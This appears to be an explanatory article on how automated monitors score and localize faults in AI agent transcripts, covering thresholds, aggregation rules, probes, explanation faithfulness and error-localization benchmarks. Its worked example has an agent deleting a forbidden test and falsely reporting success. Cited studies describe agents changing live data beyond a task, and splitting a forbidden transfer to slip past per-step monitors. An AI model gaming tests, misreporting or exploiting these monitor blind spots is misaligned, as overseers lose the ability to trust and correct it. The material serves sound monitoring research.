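# Localized Evidence and Suspicion Scores in the Automated Monitoring of AI Agents

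## What can a monitor tell a human reviewer?

Automated monitoring of AI agents uses software, usually another AI model, to check what an agent has done and pass doubtful cases to a person. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task, such as searching a company's files or repairing a program, over many steps. It uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and it chooses each step without waiting for approval.

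A transcript is the full record of one run. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for the British government, lists the usual contents: the task instruction, the agent's comments as it works, its tool calls, and the tools' outputs. A step is one numbered action or message, and a span is a marked stretch of steps, text or code. A monitor reads the transcript and produces a report on it, and a human reviewer decides what to do about that report.

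Monitors can be very simple. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, use the word "scanner" for any automated method of finding patterns in logs, including keyword search. To find runs in which an agent had refused its task, they searched for phrases such as "dangerous" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others that used different words, so they then used a language model to read the whole transcript.

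### The deleted test

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. A test is a short program that checks whether another program works. This one checks that a discount code never makes an order's price negative, and it fails because the company's shop software has a bug. The company's instructions include the rule "Do not delete or disable tests."

The run takes 60 steps. For the first 40, the agent reads files, edits the discount code and reruns the test, which keeps failing. At step 41 it deletes the test. It then runs the remaining tests, tidies some formatting, and at step 60 reports that it has fixed the problem and all tests pass. The remaining tests do pass, but the bug is still in the shop.

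The example is invented, but the behavior is common enough to have a name, reward hacking. An agent reward hacks when it meets the measure of success without doing the work the measure was meant to track. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, calls it a growing problem with agents.

### Why nobody reads everything

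A check on the outcome alone would pass the agent's work because all the tests passed, so someone has to look at how the agent achieved that result. The AI Security Institute found the same problem with pass rates, the share of attempts that succeed, when it examined 6,390 transcripts of agents built on nine models attempting 71 hacking exercises. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. A pass rate would count such attempts as failures without showing why they failed.

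Many of those transcripts were as long as a novel. At eight hours each, even a thousand transcripts of that length would take one person more than four working years to read.

AI developers have far more material to review. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's internal monitor had covered tens of millions of coding transcripts in five months. Twenty million would average more than 130,000 a day. The monitor reviewed each transcript within 30 minutes of completion, assigned it a category and severity level, and alerted staff when it found cause for concern. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers before the human response.

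Reading a sample helps only partly. Dubois and colleagues recommend it for getting to know a set of transcripts, and suggest reading only the start and end of some to get through more of them. That shortcut would fail here because the transcript starts with a reasonable request and ends with a report of success. Everything wrong with the run is in the middle, or is noticeable only to someone who knows what happened there.

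### Where, why and how sure

A monitor that had picked up the deletion could report it in several ways.

| Kind of report | What the reviewer receives | Where the fault is | Why it is a fault | How sure the monitor is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion score | 0.83 | – | – | Yes |
| Label | "Test tampering" | – | In outline | – |
| General explanation | "The agent made the tests pass without repairing the software." | – | Yes | – |
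| Step number | Step 41 | Yes | – | – |
| Quotation and rule | Step 41: "delete test_discount". The instructions forbid deleting tests. | Yes | Yes | – |

A suspicion score is one number for a whole transcript, with higher numbers meaning more suspicious. Localized evidence is a report that names the step or span at fault, usually with a quotation and a reason, as in the table's last row. A monitor's report can contain any combination of location, reason and confidence. In one sample output from Dubois and colleagues, the monitor marks a refusal as partial and explains that the agent refused at message 3 and continued at message 7, but gives no confidence level. In another, it quotes a suspicious phrase from message 5 and gives "unsure" as its verdict.

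A monitor can also get the step, the reason or the score wrong independently of the others. It might name the right step, 41, but give a wrong reason, such as that the agent had deleted a customer's data. It might give the right reason but point to step 38, where the agent only opened the test file. Or it might assign a suspicion score of 0.99 to a transcript with nothing wrong in it.

It is not always clear which step contains the fault. Step 41 contains the deletion and step 60 contains the false report of success, and a careful person could mark either. Researchers have to settle such cases before they can measure localization accuracy, which is how often a monitor names the step that independent annotators marked as the fault. Some faults have no single step. Dubois and colleagues point out that a tool times out in one call, whereas an inconsistency may become apparent only across the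 whole conversation. If the agent had never run the tests but claimed that it had, a monitor could quote the false claim but could not point to a step for the missing work.

Anyone can look up a quotation in the transcript. Language models that grade transcripts sometimes report things that are clearly not there. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise making the monitor cite the relevant passage, for example with line numbers, which reduces these errors and helps a person verify the remaining claims. A program can search step 41 for the quoted words, but that search can't determine whether the words amount to a breach of the rule.

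The meaning of a confidence score depends on how the prompt defines it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for monitors that read an agent's planned steps, uses a scale from 0 to 100, and its prompt suggests treating the score as the probability that the transcript contains something unethical. A prompt in *Back to Basics* (2026) uses the same range but reserves 100 for actions that are "highly suspicious and likely malicious". In the example of the deleted test, the deletion is certain but there is no particular sign of malice, so a monitor could reasonably return a high score under one prompt and a middling score under the other.

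A score meant as a probability doesn't always behave like one. Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes cluster their scores at particular values, such as the extremes, and that their stated confidence may be poorly calibrated. If a monitor is well calibrated, about 83 of every 100 transcripts it scores at 0.83 will turn out to be bad. Such a score doesn't measure how much harm a fault could do, so even a trivial fault can score close to 1. OpenAI's severity level is a judgment about that harm.

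### Thresholds and rare faults

Someone sets a threshold score, and items that score above it go to a human reviewer. The deleted test, which scored 0.83, goes to a reviewer if the threshold is 0.70 but not if it is 0.90.

Take 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain a real fault, and suppose that a threshold of 0.70 gives these counts:

| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
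| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of bad items that the monitor flags (90 of 100, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (495 of 9,900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad (90 of 585, or about 15%).

So a monitor that catches nine bad transcripts in ten, and wrongly flags only one harmless transcript in twenty, still produces a pile in which roughly five of every six items are harmless. The cause is the rarity of the faults. Five percent of a very large group is more than 90% of a very small one. If *p* is the share of all items that are bad, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

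$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The same monitor would have a precision of about 95% if half of all transcripts were bad, but under 2% if only one in a thousand were. In the original example, at least half of the flagged transcripts would be bad only if the monitor wrongly flagged no more than 90 of the 9,900 harmless ones, a false positive rate of about 0.9%.

Figures from a test set do not translate directly into a reviewer's workload. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests how reliably language models spot misbehavior, measures a miss rate (1 minus recall) and a false alarm rate (the false positive rate). The paper notes that too many false alarms can overwhelm the people downstream. But neither rate depends on how common misbehavior is, so a team that wants to estimate how many false alarms it will face has to supply that frequency itself.

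Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose that at 0.90 the monitor flags 60 bad transcripts and 50 harmless ones. The reviewer now reads 110 transcripts instead of 585, and more than half are bad. But the monitor now misses 40 bad transcripts instead of 10, including the one with the deleted test.

Single scores are also hard to interpret when bad transcripts are rare. The prompt in *PreAct-Bench* sets 50 as the score for when the monitor cannot tell whether anything is wrong, but it also suggests treating the score as a probability. If one transcript in a hundred is bad, these instructions conflict, because a monitor with no information about a particular transcript should put the probability at 1%, not 50%.

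False alarms are an even bigger problem for monitors that judge every step. Ten thousand transcripts of 60 steps contain 600,000 steps. If 100 of those transcripts are bad and each has one faulty step, only 100 steps are faulty. A monitor that wrongly marks 1% of harmless steps would mark about 6,000 of them. If its errors were independent, about 45% of harmless transcripts would have at least one marked step.

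### Choosing what to read and judging it

Reviewers choose which transcripts to open, then judge whether something went wrong in each one and, if so, how bad it is and what to do.

Scores help reviewers choose which transcripts to read, because they put every transcript on one scale. A team with time for 100 transcripts a day can read the 100 with the highest scores. Step numbers don't rank transcripts, since a fault at step 41 of one run is neither more nor less urgent than a fault at step 12 of another. Some monitors also select steps whether or not anything is wrong. In one set-up in *Back to Basics*, the monitor submits the numbers of the steps it relies on as evidence, and it selects every step if the transcript has fewer than ten. Such a list can't distinguish a bad transcript from a harmless one. The same prompt includes a reason to be selective: "Human attention is limited, so flagging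 every conversation is not an option."

Once the reviewer has the transcript open, a suspicion score of 0.83 is of little further use because it gives them reason to worry but nothing to check. "Step 41" gives them a place to start. Dubois and colleagues suggest that reading around a moment of interest, for example five turns before and after, can be more helpful than reading the whole transcript. Here the reviewer would read steps 36 to 46, or 11 of the 60 steps, and look back at the instructions to confirm the rule.

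Looking back at the user's instructions can change the reviewer's verdict. Suppose that in a second run the user had asked the agent to delete a duplicate test, and the agent did so at step 41. The command is the same, and a monitor might well return the same score. A reviewer with only the score must read on until they find the request, or trust the score. A reviewer with the quotation and the rule it supposedly breaks can check the instructions and find that the user wanted the deletion. A reviewer who could have judged the run correctly alone, but accepted the score and reported a fault, would be showing over-reliance, which means following the monitor when it is wrong and doing worse than one would have done unaided. Localized evidence does not prevent over-reliance, because a genuine quotation with a mistaken reason beside it may be quite persuasive.

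The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar distinction for software that reads medical scans. Its *Product Classification* has an entry for triage software, which moves urgent images forward for review and provides no other information from its analysis. According to the regulation's text, as FindLaw reproduces it, such software does not mark or highlight a specific location. Detection software is in a different class. The FDA's guidance on it describes products that mark or highlight parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities, for clinicians to use while they interpret the image.

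A radiologist still reads the scans that triage software did not move forward, only later, so a wrong score there mostly causes a delay. With tens of millions of agent transcripts, however, people will never open most of those that score below the threshold. If the monitor had given the deleted test 0.40, reviewers would have had no reason to open the transcript, even though the monitor had correctly pointed to step 41.

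## How are scores and locations produced?

### One call for the whole transcript

The simplest monitor makes one call to a language model. A program puts the transcript into a prompt with a description of the fault to look for, asks for a number, and reads the number from the reply.

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models as monitors. Apollo, a safety lab, inserted failures such as exposed passwords and unauthorized deletions into real coding sessions, producing 2,904 transcripts. Each model received a full transcript and a scoring guide for one kind of failure, then wrote a structured rationale and a severity score from 1 to 10. It was not told what Apollo had inserted or where. The reference scores came from a longer process in which several models were told about the inserted failure, so the results measure agreement with that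 process. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, where 1 would mean an identical order.

Models that found the same fault could score it very differently. In one transcript, a user asked an agent only to fix a bug and write tests, but the agent also ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. The reference severity was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but scored it 2, because the fix was right and the pipeline had finished without errors. Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. With a threshold of 6, only GPT-5.5's score would have sent the transcript to a reviewer. Averaging the scores of different models helped more than asking one model repeatedly, because repetition reduces random variation in a model's scores but doesn't correct its tendency to score leniently.

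A program can also use the probability that the model assigns to its own verdict instead of a number the model states. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tried this on 660 customer-service runs in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. Their judge, a mid-sized open model, labeled 99% of the runs failures, so its verdicts were almost useless. The probabilities behind the verdicts varied much more, but they didn't rank the runs any better than chance. A successful run could end in the same polite hand-off to a human as a failed one. Rewording the judge's question would not have helped, because success depended on the final state of a database, which the transcript didn't show.

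Some transcripts are too long for a model to read in one call. The software described in Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* splits them into segments that each fill at most 80% of the model's context window, asks the same question about each segment, and combines the answers. It can return "yes" if the answer for any segment is yes, take the mean or maximum of numerical answers, or have another model write a synthesis.

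Even when a long transcript fits in the context window, the model may handle it badly. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found that the suspicion scores of harmless and malicious runs became closer as transcripts grew longer. The scores separated again when one model first extracted the relevant facts and a second judged only those facts. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* similarly proposes having one monitor pick out excerpts and another score them.

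### A score for every step

A monitor can instead judge steps one at a time. Some systems do this while the agent is working. In OpenAI's Auto-review, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe, a separate agent approves or denies actions that would take a coding agent outside its permitted area. For a finished run, a program has to turn many step scores into one. If $s_i$ is the score of step $i$, between 0 and 1, and the run has $n$ steps, the usual rules are

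$$S_{\max} = \max_i s_i \qquad S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \qquad S_{\text{noisy-OR}} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-s_i)$$

Noisy-OR treats each score as the probability of a fault at that step. If the steps are independent, the result is the probability of at least one fault in the run.

Take the run with the deleted test, and suppose that the monitor gives step 41 a score of 0.83 and each of the other 59 steps 0.02. Compare it with two harmless runs in which every step scores 0.02:

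| Rule | Deleted test, 60 steps | Harmless, 60 steps | Harmless, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

The maximum separates the bad run clearly, but a single mistaken 0.83 would make a harmless run look just as bad. The mean ranks the bad run first only slightly, and a harmless run with 0.04 at every step would overtake it. Noisy-OR ranks the long harmless run above the bad one, because 200 scores of 0.02 combine into near certainty that at least one step was faulty. That conclusion would be right if 0.02 were the actual chance of a fault at each step, but it is often just the lowest score that the monitor tends to give.

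Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, prove that noisy-OR lies between the largest step score and the sum of all step scores. A high result can therefore come from one severe step or from several moderate ones. They do not assume that steps are independent, which is rarely realistic because a bad search result can cause a bad tool call. They choose the threshold by checking it against complete past runs. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) encounters the same buildup of small risks when it combines the risks of an agent's separate skills, and replaces the product with a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, that rule would give the deleted test about 0.05 and both harmless runs 0.02. The deleted test now ranks above the harmless runs, but the margin is nearly as small as with the mean.

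Naagarajan and Streif compared several rules for combining step scores into one score for a run, using real runs. Their monitor scored each step by how far the agent's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, lay from their average in successful runs. The maximum, which they had chosen in advance, was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance. On one set of customer-service runs, the maximum reached an AUC of 0.81, against 0.65 for the mean. On one set of arithmetic problems, the maximum again reached 0.81, but the mean reached 0.84 and the average of the three highest steps reached 0.85. They explain that a wrong answer in arithmetic disturbs several steps slightly, whereas in the customer-service failures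 the largest disturbance is at the one step where the agent gives up. A team therefore needs some idea of how its agent's failures affect the step scores before it picks a rule.

Scoring by step also produces a location with no extra work, since the program can report the highest-scoring step. Localization benchmarks measure how often that step is the right one.

### The arithmetic of many steps

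Suppose a monitor marks or clears each step and flags the transcript if it marks any step at all. If it wrongly marks a harmless step with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it flags a harmless transcript of $n$ steps with probability

$$F = 1-(1-p)^n$$

A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% per step flags about 18% of harmless 200-step transcripts, since $F = 1-0.999^{200} \approx 0.18$. To reduce $F$ to 1%, the team needs a per-step rate of $p = 1-0.99^{1/200}$, which is about 0.005%, or one harmless step in 20,000. That rate is twenty times lower, and the stricter threshold needed to reach it will usually let more real faults through.

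The same 0.1% false-alarm rate per step would flag 2% of harmless 20-step runs and 63% of harmless 1,000-step runs, so most of the runs sent for review would be long ones. In a test, this bias can be mistaken for skill at detecting failures. Naagarajan and Streif found that counting the steps, without reading them, gave an AUC of 0.72 because failing runs tended to be longer.

Real errors are not independent, which usually lowers the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags. At 0.1% per step, a harmless 200-step run contains 0.2 wrong marks on average. If no run received more than one, the monitor would flag 20% of harmless runs, the maximum possible at this error rate. If the wrong marks came in batches of ten, perhaps because an agent kept repeating one odd-looking command, it would flag only about 2%. The formula doesn't show which case applies, so a team has to run the monitor on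 whole harmless transcripts and count how many it flags.

Another remedy is to check each mark a second time. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives the same formula for a guard that reviews about 15 calls per run. The guard first collects possible violations, then rejects any that rest on, for example, a rule that doesn't apply to the situation, and flags the run only if at least one remains. If such a check rejected 95% of wrong marks, the rate of wrong marks would fall from 0.1% to 0.005% per step, and the share of harmless transcripts with a wrong mark would fall from 18% to 1%. A model that repeats its own mistakes would reject fewer wrong marks, and it might also reject some real faults.

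### Faults that no single step shows

A monitor that read step 41 without the company's instructions would detect only an ordinary file deletion. In other cases, no single step breaks a rule, even if the monitor has all the rules. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) defines these failures as sequences in which each step complies with policy but the whole does not. Yang and colleagues built a test in which an agent splits one forbidden bank transfer into several smaller ones, with harmless messages in between. If each transfer scores 0.05, the maximum and the mean can't exceed 0.05, and the noisy-OR of three transfers is only 0.14.

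He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, compared scoring an agent's individual steps with scoring its whole run. The agent used only legitimate tools but worked toward something the user had not authorized, such as copying data out or deleting logs. They tried nine ways of scoring steps with each of three models, and the best of the 27 combinations reached an AUC of 0.73. When models scored each whole run for departures from the agent's permitted role, the user's goal, and the available evidence, the AUCs were 0.97 to 0.99 on the same runs. Some of that gain probably comes from better questions rather than from reading more text, because the comparison changed both at once.

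He and colleagues built a monitor that makes about one call per step. Each call includes the task, the earlier steps, and a running record of what the agent has completed. Fixed formulas then add up the deviations, so a reviewer can repeat the calculation and see where the deviations began to accumulate.

### How much should one call read?

If one step gives a monitor too little information, the monitor could judge several steps together. This would also cost less to run and leave fewer chances for a false alarm. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, tested the idea in a controlled experiment on monitors that approve planned actions before an agent carries them out.

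The researchers started with correct plans for two settings, a retail help desk and a collection of everyday apps. In each plan, they replaced one action with a wrong one that the system would have accepted, such as exchanging an item for a variant the customer had not requested. The correct and faulty versions therefore differed only in that action. Six models judged both versions in separate calls, seeing 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 actions, always ending at the position of the altered action. Everything else stayed fixed, so a change in the verdict had to come from the number of actions shown.

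Han and colleagues subtract the share of clean plans rejected from the share of faulty plans rejected, and call the difference informedness. A monitor that rejects everything catches every fault and scores zero. Their main judge, Llama-3.3-70B, produced these results in the retail setting:

| Actions per call | Faulty plans rejected | Clean plans rejected | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.346 |
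| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.602 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.347 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.108 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.035 |

With eight actions, the judge rejected 29 of the 31 clean plans, so its rejections carried almost no information, even though the second column looks best at that length. All six models did best with one or two actions in both settings. Stronger models started with higher scores, but their scores also fell as the number of actions grew. In retail, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 0.953 with one action to zero with eight.

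The instructions required the judge to name a specific fault at a specific step before rejecting a plan, and ruled out uncertainty as a reason. The judge still rejected nearly all the clean plans, so this requirement did not prevent it from reporting faults that did not exist.

Much of the decline came from missing information. The agent had not yet carried out the planned actions, so a judge reading eight of them lacked results it would have seen when reading one. When the researchers supplied those results, the judge rejected 29% of clean eight-action plans instead of 93.5%, and informedness rose from 0.035 to 0.490. Two actions was still the best length. In the apps setting, supplying the available results removed only 38% of the rise in false rejections.

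So the experiment applies most directly to monitors that approve plans in advance. A monitor that reads a finished transcript also has the tool results, so a longer review should harm its performance less. The retail figures for clean plans come from only 31 plans. The table may, however, make long reviews look better than they are, because the error always came last. A smaller judge caught every error in the last of eight positions, but only 24% of those in the fourth.

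### Quotations that a program can check

When a model reads many steps at once, a program has to prompt it for a location. Meridian Labs' software numbers the messages [M1], [M2] and so on, and the model cites those numbers in its explanation. The software then turns each citation into a link to the original message. If the software splits a transcript into segments, the numbering continues from one segment to the next, so each citation still refers to only one message.

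A link of this kind shows that message 41 exists, but not that it contains what the model described. A stricter monitor also requires the model to quote the exact words. OpenAI's code-reviewing model CriticGPT was stricter still, using a search procedure that forced it to quote code. For the deleted test, the program searches step 41 for the quoted command, ignoring differences in spacing. If it finds the words only in step 38, it can correct the step number. If it finds them nowhere, it can discard the claim or query the model again.

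A search for a quotation as short as "test" would match almost every step of this run. The word "delete" also occurs in the company's instruction not to delete tests, so the program should check who wrote the matching message. The monitor's input must also include the relevant rule. By default, Meridian Labs' software leaves out system messages, where companies often put their standing instructions. A monitor set up that way could quote the deletion exactly without identifying it as a violation.

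### Reading activations token by token

A model's activations offer a cheaper signal than a second model's opinion. For every token, which is a word or part of a word, the model computes a list of several thousand numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those numbers. In its simplest form it gives token $i$ the score

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the list of activations, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The agent has already computed the activations in the course of its work, so the probe adds very little cost. By comparison, the single models that Apollo recommends cost between $0.04 and $0.42 per transcript, or $800,000 to $8.4 million for 20 million transcripts. The catch is that a probe needs access to the agent's internals, which an outside company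 using a commercial model usually lacks.

How well token scores work as locations depends on the training labels. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations in a model's answers. A second model with web search produced the labels by marking invented spans, and a human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. Taking the highest token score in each span gave an AUC of 0.87, against 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meaning varies. But the marked spans were often longer than the error. For example, only the last digits of "born in 2002" may be wrong.

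Probes for agents usually learn from labels on whole runs. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on coding runs that a judge had labeled by whether the final code and tests contained a shortcut, such as tampering with a test. One version averages the eight highest token scores. Combined with other summaries and with features of the finished files, it reached an AUC of 0.997 at telling shortcuts from honest work on the same problem. But the labels didn't mark which tokens were at fault, so the probe's highest-scoring tokens are only a guess at the location. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) averages token scores over the whole answer and explicitly does not treat them as true labels. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary probes gave heavy weight to topic words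 and misclassified talk of strategy inside a game as harmful intent. Such a probe might well score the word "delete" highest in an instruction not to delete tests.

The labels also determine what a high score means. When Jiang and colleagues trained monitors only on shortcuts that had succeeded, the monitors' AUCs for detecting attempted shortcuts fell to between 0.13 and 0.65 on problems where the agent could edit the tests. Such a monitor could give a low score to an agent that deleted one test and then failed another.

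The choice between mean and maximum also arises with much longer inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) hid requests for help with cyberattacks in very long prompts full of ordinary code, then tested probes on them. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
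|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Highest token for each of 20 learned detectors, added up | 0% | 82.14% |
| Weighted average in ten-token windows, then maximum | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The moving average in the second row updates at each token as $m_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)m_{j-1}$, with $\alpha = 0.5$, so it rises during a short burst of high scores and then fades. The mean obscured the attack by averaging its scores with those of the harmless code around it, while using the highest single-token scores produced a false alarm in most long prompts. Windows of ten tokens kept both missed attacks and false alarms low, though part of their advantage came from a more elaborate probe. These were users' prompts, not agent transcripts, but a single bad command in a long agent run presents the same problem.

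### When a genuine quotation isn't the reason

Suppose the monitor scores the deleted test at 0.83 and quotes the deletion, and the program finds the quoted words in step 41. The quotation and the rule are both real, but the score may still have come from something else, such as the 40 steps of failed attempts or the length of the run. The model generates its explanation token by token, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes what determined the score.

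The order of the output reveals little about how a judge reached its score. Apollo found that its judges typically first stated a score 60–80% of the way through their replies. Only text written before that point could have influenced the score, and the model may already have been leaning toward a number when it chose what to quote.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which studies models that rank summaries, calls an explanation faithful if it reflects exactly the evidence that determined the decision. It calls an explanation rationalized if people find it persuasive but it cites features that did not cause the decision. To tell the two apart, the paper keeps the evidence fixed and changes a cue that should be irrelevant. For an agent monitor, that cue might be the name of the company that made the agent. If changing the name changes the score but the explanation still cites only the deletion,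 the explanation has left out part of the cause.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses a more direct test. The researchers inserted a hint into a model's private reasoning, which led it to leave an expected item out of a list. They then asked the model why it had left the item out, and sorted the replies by whether it disclosed the hint, made up another reason, or evaded the question. As the title indicates, models tended not to disclose the hint.

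Another test is to remove the cited evidence and run the monitor again. If replacing the deletion at step 41 with a harmless action lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.10, the score depended on the deletion, but if it stays at 0.80, the score depended mainly on something else. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) used removal to test explanations of money-laundering alerts, checking whether the model revised its reasons and citations when an important item was removed. A system that only retrieved documents for the model to cite scored 0.57 for faithfulness on this test. The documents were genuine, but the system often failed to adjust when one was removed. Adding a step that checked explanations against altered versions of the case raised the faithfulness score to 0.76.

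Removal can mislead when a run contains two faults. The false report at step 60 might by itself keep the score high, so taking out the deletion would change the score little, even though the monitor relied on both.

An unfaithful quotation is often harmless to a reviewer. If step 41 plainly breaks the rule, the reviewer can act on it regardless of what produced the 0.83. The quotation becomes a problem when the quoted step turns out to be innocent, for instance because the user had asked for the deletion. A reviewer who assumes that the quotation explains the score will then close the case, and if something at step 52 produced the score, nobody will look there.

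## How often do monitors name the right step?

In most tests of localization accuracy, annotators mark the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success.

### The decisive error

Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, spell out the test. Replace the action at one step with a correct one, leave every earlier step as it was, and let the rest of the run unfold correctly. If the run would now succeed, that step contains a decisive error. Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, use the same definition. If $\tau$ is the run, $\tau_{t\to a}$ is the run with action $a$ in place of step $t$, and $Z$ is 1 for failure and 0 for success, the step to name is

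$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{some action } a \text{ gives } Z(\tau_{t\to a}) = 0\,\}$$

Taken literally, the formula would mark one of the first steps as the error in almost any run. In the example of the deleted test, an agent that wrote the right repair at step 2 would also have succeeded. Annotators therefore also have to check that the step was a mistake. Wang, Xie and Huo told their annotators to mark an error only once the agent had settled on a wrong direction, so trying out a wrong hypothesis doesn't count. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) requires a decision that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and that took the task off any path to a solution.

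Even with that condition, the decisive error in the deleted-test example could be at step 41, step 60 or an earlier step. Suppose that at step 12 the agent wrongly decided that the bug was in the rounding of prices, and then spent steps 13 to 40 editing the wrong function. The decisive error is at step 12 if failure means that the bug is still in the shop, at step 41 if it means breaking the company's rule, and at step 60 if it means misleading the company. If success only means that the remaining tests pass, the run succeeded and has no decisive error.

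Annotators who share a guideline still agree fairly well. The usual measure is kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Rahman and colleagues report 0.73 for the choice of step, and Wang, Xie and Huo report 0.78. Wang, Xie and Huo also tested their labels on 30 randomly chosen runs by correcting the labeled step and letting the agent continue from there. All 30 runs then succeeded, although correcting some other step might have worked too.

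Part of this agreement comes from leaving out the difficult cases. Wang, Xie and Huo started with 500 runs and kept 102, after discarding those with ambiguous tasks, tests for unstated requirements, or more than one failing test. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, because the failure built up gradually. A monitor in daily use would have to handle all of these kinds of runs.

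### Who&When, then and now

Zhang, Yin and colleagues released the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, in 2025. It has 184 failed runs by teams of agents on general tasks such as finding information on the web. A program assembled the teams in 126 of the runs, which average about nine steps, and people built the teams in the other 58, which average 52 steps.

Early scores were low. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) reran two of the original prompts with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which named the right step in 14–23% of the program-assembled runs and 5–17% of the hand-built ones. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the program-assembled runs, where a random guess is right 11.9% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 45.2%, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% over repeated attempts.

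Accuracy on these short runs has therefore at least doubled since GPT-4o, but GPT-5.5's successors improved on it only slightly. The models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, so they may have missed some of the evidence they needed.

The other 2026 benchmarks cover different kinds of work and mostly longer runs. Their published scores come from models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so they may understate what the newest models can do.

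### Noticing a failure and finding it

Rahman and colleagues included both failed and correct runs in their benchmark, Traverse, which lets them compare the two abilities on the same transcripts. Its agents repaired software (600 runs), worked in a computer terminal (721) or analyzed biological data (102). Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Each judge model then had to decide whether a run contained a mistake and, if so, name the first one. GPT-5.5 produced these results:

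| | Software | Terminal | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs in the benchmark | 306 of 600 | 541 of 721 | 38 of 102 |
| Failed runs flagged | 82% | 98% | 79% |
| Correct runs flagged | 55% | 80% | 11% |
| Exact step named | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Named step within one of the right one | 33.7% | 41.5% | 73.7% |
| Named step within three | 48.7% | 53.5% | 78.9% |

The rates for correct runs follow from the precision and recall that Rahman and colleagues report. No model did better than GPT-5.5 at naming the exact step in the terminal and science runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in the software runs, naming the exact step 26.8% of the time.

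GPT-5.5 noticed most of the failed software runs but named the right step in only about a fifth of them. Even among the failures it noticed, it named the right step at most 27% of the time in the software runs and at most 33% in the terminal runs. Rahman and colleagues conclude that noticing a failed run is much easier than finding where it went wrong.

The third row makes that conclusion less comfortable. GPT-5.5 also flagged more than half of the correct software runs and four-fifths of the correct terminal runs. The paper's main measure of detection is F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

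$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On software, GPT-5.5 had the best F1 of the six judges, at 69.9%. Flagging every run would have scored 67.5%, because just over half of the runs had failed. On the terminal runs, the best judge scored 88.2%, and flagging every run would have scored 85.7%. GPT-5.5's verdicts on whole terminal runs were not far above guessing. It named the right step 21.9% of the time, which is low but well above the roughly 4% expected from picking a step at random in a 28-step run, the average length for software.

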